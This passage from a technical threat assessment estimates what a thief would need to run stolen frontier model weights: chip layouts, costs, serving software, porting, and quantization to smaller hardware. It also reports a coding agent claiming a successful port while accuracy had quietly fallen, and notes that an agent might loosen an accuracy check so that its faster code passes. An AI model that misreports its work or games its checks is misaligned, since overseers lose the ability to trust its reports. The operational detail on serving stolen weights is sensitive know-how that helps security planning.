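That advantage varies between comparisons. Another version, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, puts the node at $0.16 and the rack at $0.13 when each user gets 105 tokens per second, and the node at $0.30 and the rack at $0.19 at 154 tokens per second. For the smaller Kimi K2.6 and its sister models, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the node at $0.21 and the rack at $0.06 at 61 tokens per second, but shows no difference at 99. Fast service requires small batches, which give a big system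 little work to divide among its chips.

Commercial providers can't afford idle chips. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) treats running at a large fraction of the hardware's peak as a basic requirement of the business. A thief who needs only a few million tokens may not care what each one costs. One who does care can get part of the providers' savings by running several agents at once, since seven sessions on one node cost less than half as much per token as a single session.

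### Three ways to divide a model

An operator can divide K3 among chips in three basic ways, which put very different demands on the links.

**Tensor parallelism** cuts every layer into slices and gives each chip one slice. All the chips work on the same token at once, so their memory bandwidths add up. But each chip produces only a partial result, and the chips have to sum these results, an operation called an all-reduce, before any of them can go on. A plain implementation does this twice per layer, after the attention part and after the experts, or 186 times per token in K3. Each all-reduce sums a vector of 7,168 numbers from every chip.

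**Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip a run of whole layers. With eight chips, K3's first 12 layers sit on one chip, the next 12 on another, and so on, so a token's data crosses a link only seven times. K3 sends more data than usual at each crossing because its layers can also use summaries of earlier layers. Each transfer can include nine vectors, which total about 129 KB at 16 bits per number. A single user's token is on only one chip at a time while the others sit idle, so the ceiling drops from 467 tokens per second to the 58 that one chip's bandwidth allows.

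**Expert parallelism** keeps each expert whole and spreads the experts over the chips. In every layer, the software sends each token's vector to the chips that hold its 16 experts, then collects the results. If the vectors go out at 8 bits per number and return at 16, the traffic is about 16 MB per token over 92 layers. For a single user, the load is uneven. With eight chips and 16 randomly chosen experts, the busiest chip typically has about four of them, twice the average, and the other chips wait for it to finish.

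| Method | Exchanges per token | Data per token | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 chips | 186 | 2.7 MB of partial sums | One user, very fast links |
| Pipeline, 8 stages | 7 | up to 129 KB per crossing | Long prompts, slower links |
| Expert | 184 | about 16 MB | Large batches, high-capacity links |

Moonshot designed K3 to limit expert traffic by compressing each vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it out. SemiAnalysis notes that this let K3 use twice as many experts per token as Kimi K2 without sending more data.

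SemiAnalysis also derives how long expert traffic takes relative to the experts' arithmetic:

communication time / arithmetic time = (P × F) / (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

P is the number of bytes sent per number, there and back; F is a chip's operations per second; m is the inner width of an expert, 3,072 in K3; B is the speed of a chip's link in bytes per second; and E is the number of chips. For 64 B300s with P = 3 and a peak of 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second each, the ratio is about 0.9 over NVLink, which carries 900 GB per second in each direction, so the chips can exchange data while they calculate. Over a 400-gigabit network link, which carries 50 GB per second, the ratio is about 16. Real chips run below their peak speed, which lowers the ratio, but the network would still slow them down in large batches.

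Operators often combine the methods so that the heaviest traffic stays on the fastest links. Nvidia's deployment guide for Moonshot AI's model lists a layout for 32 H200s with tensor parallelism within groups of eight and a four-stage pipeline across the four groups.

### The best layout for long prompts

LMSYS compared layouts for prefill on eight GB300s, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and varying only how the chips divided the work. In the pipeline layout, it split each prompt into chunks. While the second chip worked on the first chunk, the first chip could start on the next one, so all eight chips were soon busy.

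According to the SGLang walkthrough of Moonshot AI's model, communication that the chips couldn't overlap with calculation took 9.38 ms per thousand tokens with tensor parallelism and 0.88 ms with the eight-stage pipeline. The difference is large compared with the arithmetic itself, which would take about 10 ms per thousand tokens at peak 16-bit speed.

The pipeline processed between 1.45 and 1.72 times as many prompt tokens as a hybrid that split the attention parts and kept the experts whole. A shallower pipeline, with four stages of two chips each, did no better than the hybrid. It still needed all-reduces within each pair, and it had too few stages to hide the time its handovers took.

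The eight-stage pipeline did worse only when a single request was running, because filling and emptying the pipeline takes time. LMSYS dismisses this case because it considers a prefill machine with so little work misconfigured. But the case might be normal for a thief with one analyst and one server, and tensor parallelism would then be better for both prefill and decode. Large operators avoid a compromise between the two by running them on separate groups of chips.

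### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips when eight are enough

Plain tensor parallelism on eight chips is enough to run K3. AMD (2026) confirmed this with its own MI355Xs, though it added that peak performance was not the goal. In a preview published five days before the weights came out, vLLM (2026) had listed large-scale expert parallelism as a requirement of K3's size.

Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators because inference becomes more efficient when more chips share fast links. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) calls this recommendation a footnote rather than a plan for sizing a cluster. Most of the efficiency gain comes from memory. If each chip keeps all the attention weights so that it can serve its own users, eight B300s have about 16 GB per chip left for the cache. With 64, each chip's share of the other weights shrinks to 23 GB, leaving about 178 GB per chip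 for the cache.

More cache allows larger batches, which make better use of each expert. On average, an expert receives one token for every 56 in the batch. With eight users, most of the experts that the chips read serve a single token, while with 5,600 users each expert serves about a hundred. Larger batches only help if the links between chips are fast enough, so the 64 chips have to be tightly connected. vLLM warns that network bandwidth can limit each user's speed when operators spread the experts widely.

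At launch, though, 64-chip layouts were not clearly better. LMSYS tried several combinations of prefill and decode groups, including expert-parallel ones, and got its best results with groups of eight chips. The cloud company CoreWeave puts up to nine copies of K3 in one 72-chip rack, each on eight chips, and keeps each copy's traffic on NVLink. These results come from early software, and LMSYS used fairly short prompts, but they suggest that a thief with eight to 32 chips loses less performance than Moonshot's recommendation implies, especially if only a few people use the model.

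### Slower networks

Many thieves would have to join several older servers over a network. The cloud provider Hyperstack ran K3 this way on 32 H100s in four servers, which together rented for $64 per hour. It used tensor parallelism across all 32 chips, a setup that vLLM's launch guide doesn't list. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started, and it answered questions, called tools and read an image with its full context window available.

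SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running K3 on H200s, which requires at least two servers, at $4.85 per million tokens with about one session at a time. On a single B300 node with one session, the cost is $0.30 per million tokens. The H200 has about 60 percent of the B300's memory bandwidth and costs roughly half as much per hour, so the chips alone can't explain the 16-fold difference. The network between the servers and the shortage of memory for the cache probably each account for part of it.

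Splitting a model across servers can also rule out other improvements. In its account of Moonshot AI's design, SemiAnalysis reports that it had to use a two-stage pipeline to fit K3 on two B200 nodes, and that speculative decoding did not work with that pipeline. A lone user on that system would miss a roughly threefold speedup.

There appear to be no published measurements of K3 running over home networks or the public internet, but the number of exchanges gives a rough estimate. The table shows how long one token would spend on link delays alone. The pipeline figures include an eighth crossing to return the finished token to the first chip.

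| Delay per exchange | Example | Tensor parallelism | Eight-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | Chips in one server | 0.9 ms | 0.04 ms |
| 50 microseconds | A slower data-centre network | 9.3 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 1 ms | An office or home network | 186 ms | 8 ms |
| 20 ms | The internet | 3.7 seconds | 160 ms |

Tensor parallelism is far too slow over the internet, at about one token every four seconds. Expert parallelism needs almost as many exchanges and would be no faster. An eight-stage pipeline could in principle generate about six tokens per second, but each stage needs nearly 200 GB of fast memory, which no gaming computer has. One of K3's layers takes about 17 GB, so a gaming card with 32 GB can hold only one. A group of volunteers or a criminal with a network of hijacked gaming computers would need to link about 92 such cards in a row. With a 20 ms delay between each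 card and the next, each token would take nearly two seconds.

Long prompts would be harder still, because the amount of data starts to matter as well as the delay. At 129 KB per token, an 8,192-token prompt sends about 1 GB over a link late in the pipeline. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take around 85 seconds to send it.

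## How hard is the serving software to get working?

A thief with enough chips and fast links still needs software to run the model on them. This serving software loads the weights, manages the cache, batches requests and turns each conversation into the exact sequence of tokens the model requires. In every layer, it starts a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the accelerator, such as multiplying a vector by a table of weights. It then separates the model's output into reasoning, answer and tool calls, which are requests to run other programs, such as a web search.

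All of this is free for K3. vLLM's launch guide gives a single command that starts the model on eight B300s. At launch, K3 support relied on unreleased versions of other software, so the command worked only inside vLLM's Docker images, which package a program with everything it depends on.

Umans, a small inference company, had no early briefing from Moonshot and started with only the public files. According to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, it had K3 online on the day of release. Within a day, K3 was passing Umans' tool-calling tests on two nodes of eight B200s each, and the same system later handled a prompt of 1,047,888 tokens. Umans had to write only small patches, mainly for memory allocation and for limiting how many requests run at once. The B200 system could safely run only two agent sessions at a time, and it stalled when Umans tried four or eight. Umans already operated other large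 models, so its experience is a guide to what a competent professional team can do, rather than what a beginner can do.

For a stolen closed model, the remaining work depends on what else the thief copied.

| What the thief has | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| Weights and the developer's inference code | Get the code running on other machines, without the developer's internal systems |
| Weights and a configuration file | Write whatever the public software lacks |
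| Weights alone | Work out the architecture, then write whatever the public software lacks |

Having the weights alone is probably the least common situation. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* argued that anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code too. This fits RAND's view that companies find the architecture harder to protect than the weights. But someone who buys the weights from a thief, or finds them online, may get nothing else.

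The developer's code contains every formula the model needs, so a thief who has the code can run the model without understanding its design. The code may still be awkward to move if it depends on the company's private libraries and tools, though a thief who copied a complete image of a working server would avoid most of this trouble.

### What K3 broke in vLLM and SGLang

A thief who has a model's configuration file has little work left if public software already includes every part the file names. LMSYS describes Kimi K2.5 as such a case, closely related to models that SGLang already served. K3 was much harder to support because it broke several of the software's assumptions at once.

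| What the software assumed | What K3 does | What engineers had to write |
|---|---|---|
| Cached data for a token never changes | 69 layers overwrite a fixed-size memory with every token | New ways to save, restore and share that memory |
| A layer needs only the running result of the layers before it | Layers also draw on stored summaries of earlier layers | New paths through the software, and kernels to combine the summaries |
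| Experts work on full-length vectors and use a common formula called SwiGLU | Experts work on shortened vectors and use a formula called SiTU | New expert kernels |
| A text template can lay out the conversation | A Python program builds the token sequence directly | A new program for the input and another for the output |

SGLang's developers also had to build K3's image processing from scratch.

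vLLM considered the hardest part to be prefix caching, the reuse of saved work when two requests start with the same text. For K3, this requires copies of the linear-attention memory from the right points in the text. vLLM's older design allowed reuse only at the boundaries of large memory blocks. Two requests with almost identical prompts could therefore miss the chance to share anything. The new design can save a copy partway through a block.

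A thief could do without prefix caching, which vLLM left off by default for K3 at launch. They would need the correct formulas for attention and the experts, a way to divide them among chips, and the right input format.

The public teams also had a lot of help. vLLM reports that Moonshot shared the architecture before releasing the weights, and contributed the first version of the model code and the prefix caching. Nvidia wrote kernels for K3's linear attention and for combining the summaries of earlier layers, and AMD prepared a version for its own chips. Selected companies tested the software before the release. At vLLM's suggestion, Moonshot waited 11 days after announcing K3 before publishing the weights, so that the engineers could work on a finished model. A thief would have none of this help. Neither vLLM nor LMSYS reports how many people worked on K3 or for how long, so their accounts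 can't be used to estimate the labour a thief would need.

But the results of that work are now public. The vLLM team says that its new cache system benefits every model that combines linear and ordinary attention. A closed model with a similar design would be easier to run today than before K3.

### How much speed comes from tuning

LMSYS published SGLang's speed at each stage between its first working version of K3 and the launch version, measured with one user and no speculative decoding. Over 15 steps, the speed rose from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens per second, so the time per token fell from 22.6 ms to 8.9 ms. The table groups the steps as LMSYS does, and its last column is calculated from the speeds.

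| Kind of change | Tokens per second gained | Time saved per token |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer kernel launches and less copying | 19.9 | 7.0 ms |
| Kernels from Nvidia or developed with it | 10.3 | 2.2 ms |
| Faster exchanges between chips | 27.6 | 3.4 ms |
| Running or merging the remaining steps together | 10.4 | 1.1 ms |

Faster exchanges between chips added the most tokens per second, partly because this change was made later, when each millisecond saved raised the speed more. Half the time saved came from launching fewer kernels and copying less data, which takes patience more than inside knowledge. If SGLang had lacked Nvidia's kernels and the other changes had saved just as much time, K3 would still have run at about 90 tokens per second.

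The first working version ran K3 at 44 tokens per second, about two fifths of the final speed. That is about 33 English words per second, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning take seven and a half minutes instead of three. This could be fast enough for a thief with a few users. A thief's own first version might well be slower, though, because SGLang's developers knew the architecture and started from a mature program.

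### Errors that leave the output looking right

Software that gives slightly wrong results may be harder to notice than software that runs slowly. SGLang's developers had this problem with K3's gates, the numbers that control how much of its linear-attention memory the model keeps at each new token.

When K3 rejects some of the draft model's guesses, SGLang has to bring the memory to the state it would have had without the rejected ones. It stores the inputs for every guess, then replays only the accepted ones. An early version recalculated the gates during this replay with a slightly different formula. LMSYS reports that the memory drifted away from its true values even though every output looked correct. The current version reuses the original gate values, so the memory matches exactly.

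A simplified calculation shows how a tiny error can grow. Suppose each new token multiplies what the memory holds about earlier text by a gate, and every gate comes out 0.1 percent too low. After n tokens, the old information has

0.999ⁿ

of its proper strength. That is 90 percent after 100 tokens but only 37 percent after 1,000. A short test question might not reveal the fault, while a long document or a long chain of reasoning could go badly wrong.

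SGLang's developers checked K3's accuracy on a set of school maths problems after each speed improvement. A thief could compare benchmark scores with the published ones, or send the same prompts to the public service run by the model's developer and compare the answers. Neither check is possible if the model is unreleased. Small differences don't prove that anything is wrong because, as LMSYS points out, the same arithmetic can give slightly different results on two sets of GPUs.

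### Open models that scored badly at first

Engineers with the official weights have often made mistakes that left a model running but performing worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer running Kimi K2 on a test with over 1,200 expected tool calls. Only 218 worked at first, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

The main cause was that vLLM silently dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn in a conversation, so K2 often continued the text instead of calling a tool. In some conversations, the software also turned an empty message into stray characters in the prompt. A third fault made vLLM reject valid tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. Moonshot's fixes raised the number of successful calls more than fourfold. Over 300 calls were still invalid, partly because vLLM had no equivalent of the component in Moonshot's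 service that stops K2 from calling unavailable tools.

Wrong settings can do similar damage. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported in August 2025 that Microsoft's Azure had scored only 80 percent with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b because it was running an old version of vLLM. That version ignored requests for more reasoning and always used the medium setting.

Artificial Analysis (2026) compared commercial providers of open-weight models with its own reference installations, which followed each developer's instructions. On a test of tool calling, some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent, against 37 percent for the reference. The worst providers of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on hard science questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Some of these differences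 may be deliberate, since providers also compress models to save money.

Moonshot AI found such differences widespread among companies serving its models, and released a set of tests for them alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that a five-minute test can catch image-processing faults, while competition maths problems with very long answers can reveal cache errors that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20s each. The tests would help a thief only if trustworthy scores were available for comparison.

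Most of the documented faults were in the input format, the output parser or the settings, and were easy to fix once found. They suggest that a thief's first working version would often be weaker than the developer's service, especially when used as an agent that makes many tool calls in a row, but they give little reason to expect that the model would remain unusable.

### Models built for other chips

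A closed developer may run its models on chips that the thief doesn't have, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The weights are numbers, so they can be used on any chip, though the developer may have arranged or compressed them to suit its own hardware. The kernels are much less portable, because they depend on how a chip stores data and performs calculations. The code that moves data between chips also has to change.

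Someone who has the developer's TPU code can read the formulas in it and write a version for Nvidia GPUs, borrowing kernels from vLLM or SGLang where they fit. Some of this work can carry over between chip families. For example, vLLM's code for K3 has separate Nvidia and AMD versions where the hardware differs, but it also includes slower, more portable versions of several kernels.

In some cases, the developer has already done the porting. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so a thief who copied the right part of its code might not need to port it. But the same report shows that keeping several versions working is hard. In August and September 2025, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers corrupted some answers from three Claude models. A fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, affected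 requests to a fourth model for almost two weeks. Anthropic had its own engineers and a correct version to compare with, both of which a thief might lack.

### Can AI agents write the missing code?

Each new architecture, compression format and chip generation needs new low-level code, according to *JAXBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can write this code for TPUs. Until recently, this work required scarce specialists, but AI agents can now do much of it.

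*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) used coding agents to write GPU kernels for common parts of language models. The kernels ran substantially faster than those in FlashInfer, a widely used library, and no human wrote or edited any of the code. People still had to set up strict correctness checks and redirect the agents when they got stuck.

Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe*, having agents write whole serving systems. One agent writes the code, another checks its accuracy and a third measures its speed. Separating these roles matters because a single agent might relax the accuracy check to make a faster version pass. On an Nvidia H100, the agents' system matched vLLM when serving Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that engineers had already optimized heavily.

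A more relevant test for K3 used Olmo-Hybrid-7B, which, like K3, mixes ordinary attention with layers that overwrite a fixed-size memory. The agents' first six versions failed the accuracy checks while the agents worked out how to save and reuse that memory. The seventh passed and ran 2.45 times as fast as vLLM, and later versions reached 3.45 times vLLM's speed. This workload suited a specialized program because every request began with the same 32,000 tokens, which vLLM had to process again each time. Kamahori and colleagues also had agents adapt an image-generating model to a MacBook, where the agents' version ran 6.27 times as fast as a basic one. All of these models were far smaller than K3, and none of the tests required dividing a model among dozens of chips.

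Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, tested porting between chip families more directly. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, to move ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. Eight projects met the main criterion, which was to preserve the original's key result or at least match its performance on a GPU. People had to intervene 2.4 times per project on average, and the AI cost $2 to $23 per project.

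Of 70 runs, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. In one case, the agent moved a project to four TPU chips and reported success, although accuracy had fallen from 86.53 to 84.89 percent. A software library had limited the size of the training updates on each chip before averaging them, instead of afterwards. Sun and colleagues caught the error because they had run the original code on a GPU.

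Their projects involved training or adapting small models, whereas a thief would run a huge one and would often move it the other way, from TPUs to GPUs. That direction may be easier, since more public software exists for GPUs. The results still suggest that agents make the code much cheaper to write, but that checking it remains a problem for anyone without a trustworthy version to compare it with.

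### Starting from the weights alone

A thief with only the weights has to work out what the program should calculate. The file shows the sizes of the model's tables, called tensors, and often gives them descriptive names. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested trying each of the standard activation functions, the simple formulas applied between multiplications, and keeping the one that works best. This would work for many models but not for K3, whose formula, SiTU, isn't standard. K3's files also contain vectors that control how much each layer uses the summaries of earlier layers. A thief could see these vectors without knowing what they were for.

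Another commenter guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the model contained. They pointed out that getting Google's open-weight Gemma to work properly took considerable effort, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty program to start from.

The range is so wide partly because it's unclear whether a thief could test guesses one at a time. The thief can feed ordinary text into the model and measure how well it predicts the next token. Suppose 20 details are unknown and each has four plausible options. 80 trials are enough if each correct choice improves the predictions by itself. But if the model produces nonsense until all 20 are right, the thief may have to try up to 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Real models probably fall between these extremes. The search would also miss any formula that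 the thief didn't think to include.

The 2026 results make the low end of the range look too high for a model built mostly from published parts. Agents can write a candidate program, test its predictions and try again many times a day, and public software already covers many of the likely designs. The upper end, a million person-years, is implausible because it equals 200 years of work by a company with 5,000 employees, and the developer designed the model with far less. The thief also has the finished weights as a guide.

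The forum guesses for cases between those extremes are too rough to plan with, and nobody appears to have published a test in which engineers or agents reconstructed an unfamiliar frontier-sized model from its tensors alone. The hardest case would be an unreleased model with several unpublished inventions, because the thief would have no public service or benchmark scores to check the reconstruction against. A former employee who remembered the design could remove much of the guesswork.

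## How far can quantization shrink a model before it gets worse?

K3 needs at least one eight-accelerator node because its weights take up 1.56 TB. A thief with less memory can shrink the files by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This introduces small errors in the weights, and the model's answers get worse once the errors are large enough. How far a thief can shrink the files depends mostly on how many bits per weight the developer originally used.

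### Rounding eight numbers by hand

In most formats, as in K3's, the weights in a small block share one scale s. For each weight w, the software stores a small whole number q:

q = round(w / s)

When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. In a simple scheme, q is an integer from −127 to 127 at 8 bits, −7 to 7 at 4 bits, and −1 to 1 at 2 bits. The software chooses s so that the largest weight in the block gets the largest q.

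The largest weight in the block below is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70/127 = 0.0055 at 8 bits, 0.70/7 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.70/1 = 0.7 at 2 bits. At 4 bits, a weight of −0.31 is divided by the scale to give −3.1, which rounds to −3. Multiplying by the scale again gives −0.3.

| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
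| 0.44 | 0.441 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −0.18 | −0.182 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.09 | −0.088 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Average error** | **0.001** | **0.021** | **0.159** |

Now suppose the last weight is 7.0 instead of 0.70. At 4 bits, the scale becomes 1.0, the other seven weights all round to zero, and the average error rises from 0.021 to 0.181. One large weight makes the grid coarser for every weight in its block, so a few outliers can cause most of the error. Smaller blocks limit how many weights an outlier affects, but each block needs its own scale, which takes up memory.

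### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. It is cheap, and anyone who has the files can do it.

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights while the model is still learning. Each step calculates the model's output with rounded weights, then corrects a more precise copy of them. Training therefore settles on weights that still work well after rounding. Moonshot trained K2 Thinking this way for 4 bits, according to a developer quoted by InfoQ (2025). According to Moonshot's description, reproduced in QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, it did the same with K3 starting from supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns from example answers.

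A thief who only wants to run the model has to rely on post-training quantization, because retraining a model of K3's size takes far more computing power than running it.

### Better ways to round

An early method, LLM.int8(), stored 99.9 percent of values at 8 bits and the outliers at 16. GPTQ rounds a matrix of weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error so far. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales them so that rounding causes less error. Rotation methods multiply the weights by a matrix that spreads each outlier over many weights. Codebook methods round several weights together to the closest entry in a table of common patterns.

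The accuracy gap between quantization methods is small at 3 bits per weight but very large at 2. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-70B, which averaged 79.0 percent on five short tests of science and common sense with 16-bit weights. At about 3 bits, GPTQ scored 77.0 percent and the codebook method QTIP 78.2. At about 2 bits, GPTQ fell to 57.4, while QTIP still scored 77.3.

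Codebooks are hard to apply to very large models, and unpacking them slows the chips down. GSQ, a method from Dadgarnia and colleagues, keeps the simple grid instead. It tries neighbouring values for each weight and chooses those that best reproduce the original model's intermediate results. At 2.13 bits, the compressed model scored 75.6 on the same tests. GSQ also works on trillion-parameter models.

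### 4-bit formats, and chips that can't calculate with them

K3's format, MXFP4, stores each weight as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the same values with blocks of 16 and finer scales, and takes 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4.25.

Researchers often compare formats by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

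perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 2 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were guessing a coin flip. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 5.72 for Qwen3.5-35B at 16 bits. This rose to 5.87 with NVFP4, and to 6.05 with a version of MXFP4 that also rounded the intermediate results to 8 bits.

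Chips older than Nvidia's B200 generation can store 4-bit weights but have no circuits for multiplying them. They usually convert the weights to 16 bits first, which makes prefill slower than it could be. Kang and colleagues showed in November 2026 that such chips can often use their faster 8-bit integer circuits without changing the weights at all. Doubling the MXFP4 values gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. If v is the stored value, e the exponent of its block's scale and E the smallest exponent in the same row, then

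q = 2v × 2^(e − E)

is a whole number, and one scale for the entire row recovers every weight exactly. An 8-bit integer can go up to 127. The method therefore works as long as the exponents in a row differ by at most three, since 12 × 2³ = 96. In seven models, between 97.9 and 99.97 percent of rows already met this condition, and the software can make the rest fit by slightly coarsening their smallest weights.

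On Apple's M5 chips, this made prefill 1.22 to 1.29 times as fast for a 125-billion-parameter model. It did not speed up decode, which depends on how quickly the chip can read the weights. A thief using older chips without 4-bit circuits would therefore be slowed only slightly, especially when prompts are short.

### Different precision for different parts

The smallest files mix several levels of precision. Their makers usually round the experts to between 1 and 3 bits and leave attention at 8 or 16 bits, because the experts hold nearly all the weights. Many of these files are in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

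An experiment in *Tied Trit-Planes* (Grella, 2026) supports this division. Grella rounded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to nine values per weight, starting with the experts and then adding other parts. With only the experts rounded, the model's first token matched that of DeepSeek's own service on all five test prompts. With almost everything rounded, the first token matched on three prompts, and the model failed a test of recall from a long text.

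The choice of sample text matters too, because it determines which weights the software protects. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, says its November 2026 method improves accuracy by 10 to 15 percent over other files of the same size. In its guide to running Moonshot AI's K3, Unsloth reports a perplexity of 2.58 for its own 594 GB version and 54.6 for another group's 619 GB version. Unsloth is judging a competitor here, but a gap that large suggests the other file is close to useless.

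### Setting half the expert weights to zero

*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, October 2026) describes MoESQ, a method that combines rounding with sparsity (setting some weights to zero). MoESQ divides each group of eight weights into four neighbouring pairs, keeps two pairs and zeroes the others. The four remaining weights take 16 bits, the record of which pairs remain takes 4, and the group's share of the scale takes 2. The total is 22 bits for eight weights, or 2.75 bits per weight.

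The software chooses the pairs and their rounded values together, by checking how closely each expert's output matches the original. This took about 28 hours on eight B200s for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, so a thief would need a full node for just over a day before moving to a smaller machine.

B200s have circuits that skip the zeros. With 500 requests running at once on eight B200s, K2.5 compressed with MoESQ generated 8,983 tokens per second, compared with 2,108 for the original 4-bit files. Most of this gain comes from calculating in 4 bits instead of 16. MoESQ was only 1.18 times as fast as ordinary NVFP4, which also calculates in 4 bits.

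### Hard reasoning suffers before general knowledge

The table shows how these methods affect large models. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several rounding methods at each precision, so its results are ranges. For K2.5, the number of bits refers to the routed experts.

| Model | Bits per weight | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
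| Qwen3.5-397B | 16 → 4.5 | Six general tests | 80.3 | 79.0 | Lee |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 → 4 | Six reasoning and coding tests | 74.8 | 74.1–77.3 | Lian |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 → 3 | Six reasoning and coding tests | 74.8 | 64.4–74.7 | Lian |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 → 3 | Three general tests | 73.0 | 68.7–71.3 | Lian |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 → 2.75 | Six general tests | 82.4 | 79.2 | Lee |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 → 2.75 | Three reasoning tests | 93.8 | 85.8 | Lee |
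| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 → 2.13 | Six general tests | 82.4 | 77.7 | Lee |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 → 2.13 | Graduate-level science | 89.3 | 76.6 | Dadgarnia |

**Knowledge and reasoning.** With MoESQ, K2.5 kept 96 percent of its average score on the general tests and 91 percent on reasoning. The reasoning loss varied widely by test. On MATH-500, a set of fairly standard competition problems, the score fell only from 96.4 to 96.3. On the much harder AIME 2025 it fell from 95.7 to 84.7, and on GPQA Diamond, the science test in the last row of the table, from 89.5 to 76.5.

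Dadgarnia and colleagues blame part of their GPQA loss on sample text that was mostly maths and code. The loss was much smaller when they compressed K2.6 with more varied text. But Lee and colleagues lost 13 points even with a varied mixture, so varying the text may not be enough to prevent the loss.

**Coding.** K2.5 at 2.13 bits scored 69.4 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, against 61.4 for the original. Discarding half the bits is unlikely to have improved its coding. The original's score was also below the one Moonshot published, so the test conditions may have reduced it. The result still suggests no large loss in coding ability.

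**Long context.** On a test of finding the right passage among similar ones, the same 2.13-bit model beat the original on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It fell slightly behind on longer ones, scoring 44.9 against the original's 46.0 on texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

Lian and colleagues report that models quantized to 3 or 4 bits can keep their accuracy on tool-use tests but need more tokens to do so.

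Quantization harms small models much more than large ones, so experiments on small models probably overstate the damage to a model like K3. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B's score on Lian and colleagues' reasoning tests fell from 72.5 to between 45.7 and 67.1.

### Compressed models write longer answers

Lian and colleagues measured how much longer a model reasons after compression:

inflation = (average tokens after − average tokens before) / average tokens before

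With the better methods, Qwen3-30B's output grew 4 to 14 percent longer at 4 bits and 19 to 60 percent longer at 3 bits. Plain rounding made it 43 percent longer even at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much with the worst 3-bit method.

The extra reasoning doesn't seem to help. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 maths problems. At 3 bits, its errors rose from 72 to 265. In 139 of those errors, the model had reached the right answer while reasoning and then moved away from it.

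Rounding changed the model's predictions most where several next words were about equally likely, often at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the model's scores for 50 such words, which shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. A thief could do the same with a small change to the serving software.

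In the worst cases, a compressed model never finishes its answer. Lee and colleagues asked K2.5 for the remainder when 54 is divided by 6. The version compressed with MoESQ answered in 281 characters. A version compressed with an older method, JSQ, found the answer early but was still repeating itself after 260,000 characters. On AIME, 88 percent of the JSQ version's attempts hit the 65,536-token limit, compared with 6 percent for MoESQ and 4 percent for the original model.

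Rounding the fixed-size memory in linear attention can cause a similar failure. In *STEPQuant* (2026), a Kimi model whose memory was uniformly rounded to 4 bits wrote an average of more than 63,000 tokens per answer on two maths competitions and got almost nothing right. K3 also has this kind of memory, but it is so small that a thief with few users has little reason to compress it.

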